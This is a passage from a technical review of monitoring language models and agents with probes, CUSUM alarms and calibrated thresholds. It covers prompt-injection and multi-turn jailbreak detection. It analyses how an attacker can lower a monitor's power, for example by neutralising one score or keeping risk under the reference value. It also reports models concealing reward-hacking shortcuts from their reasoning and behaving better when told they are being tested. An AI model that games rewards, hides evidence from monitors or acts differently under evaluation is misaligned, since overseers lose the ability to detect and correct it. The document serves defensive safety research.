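The agent uses 43.8% more tokens to achieve this gain. The experiment also does not test stopping runs at random and passing on their edits, so the alarms might add little to the benefit of a second attempt that starts with the first one's code. At a target of 10%, using saved edits produced gains of 3.0 to 4.0 points on three agents, with 21% to 37% more tokens.

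Intervening without a restart can make an agent perform worse. Wang and colleagues also tested a method in which a stronger model reviews the run and sends the agent advice. It raised the solve rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points.

A language model can keep the early part of an answer and rewrite only the rest. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* tests this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight. A CUSUM accumulates a score based on uncertainty and repetition. After an alarm, the software returns to 64 tokens before the point where the sum last reset. The model then rewrites the text from there with penalties on repeated phrases and less randomness.

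On MATH-500, in three runs over all the problems, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.5 to 2.8 points), with 5.1% more tokens used. The method corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong. Intervening at random gave an accuracy of 54.6%, but the random version intervened in 9% of answers and the CUSUM in 23%, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to timing alone.

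Further tests on one run suggest that the CUSUM was not essential. Removing the reset left accuracy unchanged at 56.2%, and always going back 1,024 tokens gave 56.8%. Going back without changing how the model writes gave 54.0%, below the 55.2% with no intervention. Taking the majority answer from five complete solutions gave 70.0% but used almost five times as many tokens.

On Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy was 16.6% with the method and 16.7% without it. The researchers recalibrated the threshold for these problems, and the monitor intervened in only 4.6% of answers. They suggest that most errors come from mathematics beyond the model's ability, which rewriting the passage would not fix.

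## Audits of alarms on new data and in deployed systems

Most of the replays tested a monitor on tasks similar to those used to set its threshold. In live use, the tasks change but the threshold stays fixed, and nobody can adjust it after seeing how each case ends. Gao simulated this by setting thresholds on calibration data and applying them unchanged to test data in four settings, ranging from single requests to an agent working in a browser.

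### Four settings, with thresholds fixed in advance

In Models Under Pressure (MUP), the monitor classifies whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation. In the LASR setting, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In the AgentDojo test environment, an attacker plants instructions in tool results, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

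Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of the two. The thresholds are set for a target false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Each entry in the last two columns gives the measured false-alarm rate and then power.

| Setting | Good calibration cases | Monitor | AUC | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
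| MUP | 69 | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| MUP | 69 | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | 372 | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
| LASR | 372 | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | Combined | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | Combined | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

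The alarms were useful on MUP and LASR. On MUP, adding activations to the text monitor raised power by 26 percentage points at the 5% target (95% confidence interval: 15 to 43). On LASR, the gain was 11 points (8 to 14). Some of the LASR test requests also appear in the training data, but on the 762 that do not, the combined monitor still had 71% power with 2.1% false alarms.

These are also the easier settings. Each needs only one check, before the model writes anything, so false alarms cannot add up over repeated checks. LASR's target is a refusal, which is often the right response, so the result is more about prediction than safety. Gao had also seen earlier results on both benchmarks, whereas the plans for AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench were finalized before their test runs existed.

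### Ten attempts as one case

The AgentDojo figures are per case. A case is one task with one planted instruction, and the agent attempts each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt crosses the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Of the 82 test cases with scorable attempts, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both, so the same case can count as both a false alarm and a detection.

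This way of counting doesn't apply to a service that runs each task once or stops at the first alarm, since stopping would prevent the later attempts.

The results depend heavily on how many attempts per case are used for calibration. With ten, the threshold has to be high enough for the worst of up to ten safe attempts, and the text monitor caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt at each case, the monitor caught 5 of 14. But samples this small support almost no conclusion about single attempts. Repeating the calculation separately for each of the ten attempts, at the 10% target, gave the text monitor a power between 5% and 94%.

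### Too few calibration cases

On ST-WebAgentBench the probe had an AUC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent good cases, fewer than the 29 needed for the 10% target or the 59 needed for the 5% target. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, so its false-alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it works well.

MUP also had too little calibration data, though the shortage was milder. With 69 good inputs, the threshold for the 5% false-alarm target is the highest score among them. At that threshold, the combined monitor had 64% power and a false-alarm rate below 1%, well under the target. Its power fell short of the 80% Gao had required at both targets, but more calibration data would have permitted a lower threshold and probably higher power.

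### Too little separation among the highest scores

LASR had enough calibration data for this effect to be small. When Gao removed the safety margin from the probe's 5% threshold, power rose only from 72% to 75%. The remaining refusals scored in the same range as the highest-scoring other requests, and more calibration data cannot separate them.

The overlap is much worse on AgentDojo. A secondary monitor, which averages activations over the whole input, had an AUC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target and only four at the 10% target.

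An AUC can be this high with no detections because it averages over all pairs of good and bad cases, while a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring good ones. Suppose a monitor scores 100 good cases and 100 bad ones as follows:

| Cases | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most good cases | 92 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Good cases that look suspicious | 8 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Bad cases | 100 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

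Every bad case outranks 92 of the 100 good ones, so the AUC is 0.92. At a 5% false-alarm rate, at most five good cases can score above the threshold, so the threshold must be at least 0.8. No bad case scores that high, so the power is zero. At an 8% false-alarm rate, a threshold of 0.4 would catch every bad case. If the scores of good and bad cases were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.92 would give a power of about 63% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

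Gao's result is less certain than the example. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true power of up to about 9%, and the data fell just short of the minimum of 40 unsafe cases that Gao had set before the test. The AUC of 0.922 was also calculated over single attempts, while detections were counted by case. When calculated over cases, the AUCs of the main AgentDojo monitors were only about 0.80.

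Gao retrained the LASR probe to rank requests well only among the highest scores, where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target its power rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A second version, trained for the 5% target, had less power than the original probe (57% versus 72%). Both retraining experiments were exploratory, since Gao already knew the test results.

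### A mismatch between calibration and use

AgentDojo's thresholds for the 10% target had a different fault. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so about 4 of the 75 safe test cases should have crossed it. Instead, 14 did, a false-alarm rate of 18.7%. The text and combined monitors each had 15 false alarms, or 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of the probe having 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%.

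That probability assumes independent cases, but several AgentDojo cases can share a user task, so the true probability is probably higher. Because of this overlap, Gao kept each user task within one part of the data. Whatever the cause, a false-alarm rate near twice the target is a practical failure, and a larger calibration set of the same kind of task might only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

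The mismatch also depends on the score. The secondary monitor raised no false alarms on the same 75 cases, so the test tasks did not simply score as more suspicious on every monitor. At the 5% target, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

### First alarms in longer agent runs

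Gao's AgentDojo monitor checks each attempt once. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that check after every step of an agent's run, and recorded when the first alarm came. Their software converts each step into standard fields, such as the action, the tool and the result, and a recurrent network turns the sequence into a risk score. In the paper's first version, the network learned to predict whether the run would end in failure within three more steps.

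Thresholds were set on successful runs, with false alarms limited to 10%. Ranking is measured by average precision, and its chance level is the share of positions in the last four steps of a failed run.

| Benchmark | Average precision | Chance | False-alarm rate | Failures caught before the last four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (browser tasks) | 0.90 | 0.36 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench (dialogue with tools) | 0.70 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 19.2% |
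| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.53 | 0.09 | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.56 | 0.07 | 10.1% | 17.8% |

The monitor ranked positions best on WebArena but gave its worst early warning there. High average precision is easier to reach on WebArena because runs average fewer than nine steps and 92% of them fail, so more than a third of all positions are positive. The monitor detected 28.7% of WebArena failures at any point in the run, nearly all of them in the last four steps. On SkillsBench it detected 95% of failures, but again almost always at the end.

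Some of this lateness comes from the training target. Training a network to predict failure within three steps penalizes high scores any earlier, even when the run is already bound to fail. In a revised version with more WebArena runs, Huang and colleagues compared this target with one that labels every step of a failed run as positive. The time left is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

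| Benchmark | Power, failure within three steps | Time left | Power, failure at any time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

Forecasting the ending gave much earlier alarms but somewhat reduced statistical power on three of the four benchmarks. False-alarm rates were between 7% and 12%. On TerminalBench, when the monitor caught a failed run, the alarm came on average less than a third of the way through.

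Much of that early warning could come from recognising hard tasks or weak agents. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, by 31 language models. As in the coding replays, knowing that a task is hard or an agent is weak would not help an operator decide whether to restart a particular attempt.

The data split also means that the test covers new runs but no new kinds of task. Even so, the false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench was above 10% for all 18 combinations of training target and random seed, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1%. All 18 results use the same 718 successful calibration runs and 718 successful test runs, so they are closer to one observation than to 18. An unlucky split could explain the excess, which is much smaller than the one Gao found on AgentDojo.

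### What developers disclose about live monitors

OpenAI's published accounts describe a shift during 2026 from reviewing agents' finished sessions towards monitoring sessions in progress. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March a version of GPT-5.4 reviewed internal coding agents' tool use and written reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can lead to an investigation, but it comes too late to stop the session.

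In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. In this case people stopped all use of the model, whereas a monitor would halt a single run.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response. Its stated purpose is to let responders intervene before an incident gets worse. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the probes check every sampled token and escalate worrying signals.

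Escalating a signal does not necessarily stop the output, because an agent may continue working while the signal is under review in later layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. This suggests that monitoring mostly flags behaviour for others to act on, though some alarms may also halt a run.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all external use in which the model calls tools, at "significant compute cost", and monitors full trajectories in internal use. The overview does not include the false-alarm rate, the number of alarms or the workload for human reviewers.

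The overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much actual misbehaviour changed. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could itself reduce the number of flags.

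Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes as a first check and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026. Anthropic's system checks the request and response together for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's system looks for cyberattacks in the input alone, so it cannot detect a response that goes wrong partway through.

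Layers like these can keep the human workload manageable. Suppose that 10 of a million agent runs are bad. A probe with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 bad runs and about 10,000 good ones. If a language model then forwards 80% of those bad runs and 2% of the good ones, people receive about 207 cases, of which 7 are bad. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.02%, but power falls to 72% because a bad run has to set off both layers. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.02% would take about 15,000 independent good runs without a false alarm. That is far more than Gao had, but a small number for a large developer.

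No developer is known to have reported using the SPRT or CUSUM on live output, though some may use them without disclosing it. OpenAI's overview, for example, describes which runs the company monitors but not the rule that turns scores into an alarm. Where probes score every token, the scores could be compared with a fixed threshold or added to a running sum.

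## Monitoring when someone is trying to avoid detection

The faults in the audits arose by accident, from tasks that had changed or from too little calibration data. But sometimes someone wants the bad output to go unnoticed, as when a user coaxes a model into giving forbidden instructions. Training can unintentionally have a similar effect if it rewards a model for bad output that a monitor misses.

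### False alarms and power against an adversary

A false-alarm guarantee applies only to good trajectories. An attacker's actions in a bad trajectory don't change how often good ones cross the threshold, so a 5% false-alarm rate stays at 5% as long as ordinary traffic stays the same.

A monitor's power has no such protection, because the attacker chooses the bad trajectories. A monitor that caught 90% of the bad cases in a test set may catch a smaller share of the cases an attacker produces.

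How far power can fall depends on how much the attacker's scores differ from ordinary ones. Let $K$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, of the scores on the attacker's whole trajectories from the scores on good ones. Any monitor that uses only these scores, with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and power $\pi$, satisfies

$$\pi \ln\frac{\pi}{\alpha} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; K$$

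The left side is the same divergence computed from the alarms alone, and reducing the scores to "alarm" or "no alarm" can't increase it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, power is at most 82% with a divergence of 2 nats, 56% with 1 nat, 17% with 0.1 nats, and 5% with zero.

### What CUSUM adds

CUSUM does guarantee something about every trajectory that passes without an alarm, whoever produced it. Let $x_t$ be the score at step $t$, $k$ the reference value and $h$ the threshold. The update never leaves the sum $S_t$ below $S_{t-1} + x_t - k$, and the sum is never negative. Applying this to every step from $i$ to $j$ gives

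$$S_j \;\ge\; S_{i-1} + \sum_{t=i}^{j}(x_t-k) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=i}^{j}(x_t-k)$$

If there has been no alarm, $S_j$ is below $h$, so

$$\sum_{t=i}^{j}(x_t-k) < h \quad \text{for every window from } i \text{ to } j$$

Over a window of $m$ steps, the average score must therefore stay below $k + h/m$. With a single threshold $c$, each score only has to stay at or below $c$, so the total excess over $k$ can reach $m(c-k)$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

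The table compares CUSUM with a single threshold at a risk score of 0.75. CUSUM uses the reference value of −0.52 and the threshold of 4 from the earlier six-token example, both in log-odds. The CUSUM column shows the highest average log-odds converted back into a risk score.

| Steps in the window | Limit under CUSUM | Limit under a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
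| 5 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The single threshold is stricter than CUSUM for one or two steps but less strict for longer stretches. A designer who worries about both cases can use both methods, but must then divide the false-alarm budget between them.

CUSUM cannot detect output whose risk always stays below the reference value $k$, which is 0.37 here. The good tokens in the example averaged about 0.13, but output could stay at 0.36 forever without raising an alarm. Lowering $k$ to the good average would close this gap, but the sum would then no longer drift downward on good output. The average run length before a false alarm would grow only as the square of the threshold $h$ instead of exponentially, so false alarms would be far more frequent at the same threshold.

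Neither rule limits harm that the score does not reflect. The bound is on the sum of the scores, so it limits harm only if every harmful step raises the score by a known amount.

### Accumulating risk over a conversation

One way to get forbidden output from a chat model is to lead up to it over several messages that each look fairly harmless. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that accumulates risk over such a conversation and runs a check before each reply. The paper defines the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers label the model's reply harmful. The lead is the number of turns from the alarm to that later point.

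The risk score comes from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model under attack. The software reduces the activations to 69 numbers, five of which measure directions that earlier research linked to refusing harmful requests. A small network turns these numbers into the score, and a CUSUM adds up the score's log-odds, using their average in harmless conversations as the reference value.

When the CUSUM is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns. A network with 1.2 million parameters predicts how the 69 numbers would change if the user's messages were drawn from recorded attacks. It does this eight times, and eight more times with messages from harmless conversations. If the CUSUM ends much higher on average after the simulated attacks than after the simulated harmless conversations, the monitor raises an alarm early. The simulation takes less than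 a tenth of a second.

The table compares SafeDream with TARS, which had the longest lead of the eight other methods on each of the three test sets. TARS retrains the model to refuse attacks, and Yan and colleagues counted a refusal as an alarm.

| Test set | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Lead in turns | TARS: false-alarm rate | TARS: lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
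| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 | 5.7% | 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 | 4.2% | 0.31 |

None of these results measures power against an attacker who knows about SafeDream. The attacks came from existing datasets and were designed to defeat language models, not this monitor. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar kinds of attack may require retraining, and they tested only one target model.

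The methods also had different false-alarm rates. Five of the other methods were safeguard models running at their default thresholds, with false-alarm rates between 11.5% and 23.8%, and on average their alarms came after the model had complied. SafeDream's advantage over them more likely comes from training on other conversations from the same datasets, while the safeguard models were used as released. The unequal rates do not explain it, because stricter thresholds would probably have made the safeguard models' alarms later still. The unequal rates do favour SafeDream over TARS, and its alarms might not come as much earlier than TARS's if the rates were equal.

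Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the subject of each attack to keep the monitor from relying on the topic. This control is sensible, but the monitor could still have learned differences in style, because attack software wrote the attack messages and GPT-4o wrote the harmless ones.

They then removed parts of the system, with these results on XGuard-Train:

| Version | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Lead in turns |
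|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

When Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM from their monitor, it caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but it also raised more false alarms. They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. Lowering a threshold has the same effects as removing CUSUM, however, so only a comparison at the same false-alarm rate could show whether accumulation helped.

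SafeDream's false-alarm rate rose without simulated futures, which is odd. Under its alarm rule, simulations can only add alarms to those from the CUSUM, so removing them should have lowered the rate. The scores or thresholds must also have changed. The risk network's training also uses simulated conversations, so some of the benefit may come from that training rather than from simulating during a live conversation.

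The CUSUM's design has two weaknesses. Each risk score is already based on the whole conversation, so adding the scores counts early evidence repeatedly, as with value estimates. And because the reference value is the harmless average, the sum has no downward drift in harmless conversations. This matters little in conversations of about five turns, the average on XGuard-Train. But if the scores varied independently, the typical sum after 50 harmless turns would be about three times as high as after five.

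### CUSUM on the prompt

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies CUSUM to the user's prompt instead of the model's output. The method looks for text that attack software appends to a request to make the model comply. It may find that text before the model writes anything, but it can't show whether the attack worked or detect an answer that goes wrong after an innocent prompt.

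The score is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each token of the prompt. The software standardises it using the median and spread of the entropies in the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions to the model). The test set had 1,012 attack prompts from five published families and 1,012 harmless prompts, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose so that a prompt's average token log-probability could not separate the two groups.

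On Llama-2-7B, the detector reached an AUC of 0.88. At the threshold with the best F1, the reported figures imply a power of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 22%. On the attack prompts, the detector never raised an alarm before the appended text began.

The experiment also allows an unusually direct comparison between accumulation and a single threshold, because both used the same scores. CUSUM raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.88 with entropy and from 0.78 to 0.92 with log-probabilities. These gains are larger than those from accumulation in most of the experiments on model output, probably because the appended text shifts the scores of many tokens in a row.

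Some of the gain may come from prompt length. A CUSUM's maximum tends to grow with length, and matching prompts on log-probability does not match them on length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried a reference value half a standard deviation below the baseline, which adds a constant to the sum at every token, and F1 rose on all six models. Either length was helping the detector, or ordinary prompts have lower entropy than system prompts, which put the lower reference value nearer the midpoint between good and bad prompts.

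The detector's advantage did not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one family of attacks out while setting the threshold and then tested on that family, the average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49. The best detector based on log-probabilities over a short window scored between 0.47 and 0.51. (These values are lower than before partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The comparison also favours the window detector slightly, since the researchers chose its best window for each test afterwards.)

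Some of the attacks were designed to get past Llama Guard, but none targeted the entropy score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say attackers may adapt to it. They don't claim that their CUSUM is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens are dependent. They recommend using it only as a first check, alongside a classifier that judges meaning.

### When training hides the evidence

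A model can become harder to monitor even without an attacker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

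Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

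If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training the figures imply:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions, but no others. Its power, the share of shortcuts it catches, falls from 89% to 64% as the model mentions a smaller share of them. The number of correct alarms falls by 10% while the number of shortcuts rises by 26%, so an operator who counts alarms would think the model had improved. The false-alarm rate need not change, so checking it may not reveal the problem. Adding up the monitor's scores would not help either, because the evidence of the unmentioned shortcuts is no longer in the text.

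Reading a model's reasoning still helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. In OpenAI research from 2025, summarised in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of cases of one trick, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. However, the reasoning can leave things out even without a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time.

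Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, developers give up a direct way to discourage misbehaviour that they can see there. They probably face the same choice with any score, including one from a probe. Training a model to lower the score can improve the model's behaviour, or it can leave the behaviour unchanged so that the score no longer reflects it. A developer who uses a score in training therefore needs a different one to find out which has happened.

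### Defences and what they cost

Schirmer and colleagues note that a monitor is only as robust to attack as the score it uses, and suggest combining several scores. The benefit depends on how the monitor combines them. Suppose two scores each have an AUC of 0.92, with normally distributed values and independent errors, and the total false-alarm rate must be 5%. The last column assumes the attacker has made one score look like that of good output.

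| Rule | Power, both scores informative | Power, one score neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| One score alone | 63% | 5% |
| Alarm if either score is high | 76% | 52% |
| Alarm only if both are high | 79% | 20% |

The rule that requires both scores is slightly better on ordinary bad cases but much worse against an attacker who has neutralised one score. If the two scores tend to miss the same cases, using both helps less under either rule.

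Layered systems often use a lightweight monitor to decide which cases a more compute-intensive one examines. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. Sending Llama Guard only the prompts with a high entropy score cut its workload by 42% without lowering F1. But an attack that does not raise the entropy score never reaches Llama Guard. Running both monitors on every prompt avoids this problem but loses the reduction in workload.

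An operator can also pick runs at random for review by people or by a slower, more thorough system. Selection doesn't depend on the monitor's score, so an attacker can't lower the chance of review by keeping the score low. But the review has to use information that the monitor lacks, or it will miss the same cases.

Random audits work well against misconduct that happens often. If reviewers examine 1% of runs and recognise 80% of the bad ones they see, each bad run has a 0.8% chance of discovery. The chance of finding at least one is 55% after 100 bad runs and 95% after about 370. A single catastrophic run will probably be missed, and even if reviewers find it, they may find it too late. Auditing 1% of a million runs takes 10,000 reviews. If those reviews find nothing, and reviewers never miss a bad run, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 of the million runs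 are bad.

Audits also supply recent, reliably labeled trajectories for recalibration. Recalibrating on fresh data keeps the false-alarm rate on target as ordinary traffic changes, but the trajectories that the operator treats as good can include undetected attacks. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a 5% target, the rule that holds on average sets the threshold so that 49 of them cross it. If 30 undetected attacks have the highest scores, only 19 of the 970 truly good trajectories cross it. The true false-alarm rate is then about 2%, which meets the target, but the higher threshold makes the monitor less likely to catch the next attack of the same kind.

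Calibration cases from tests have a further problem, because a model may behave differently when told it is being tested. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but researchers at OpenAI also report that awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

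If only 7% of test runs are bad, collecting 100 bad trajectories takes about 1,400 runs instead of 300, and the bad trajectories that still occur in tests may not resemble those in real use. Estimates of a detector's power from these tests could therefore be too high or too low. Labelled runs from deployment avoid this problem, but reviewers have to read users' real work to label them, and if bad runs are rare, most of the runs they read will be good.
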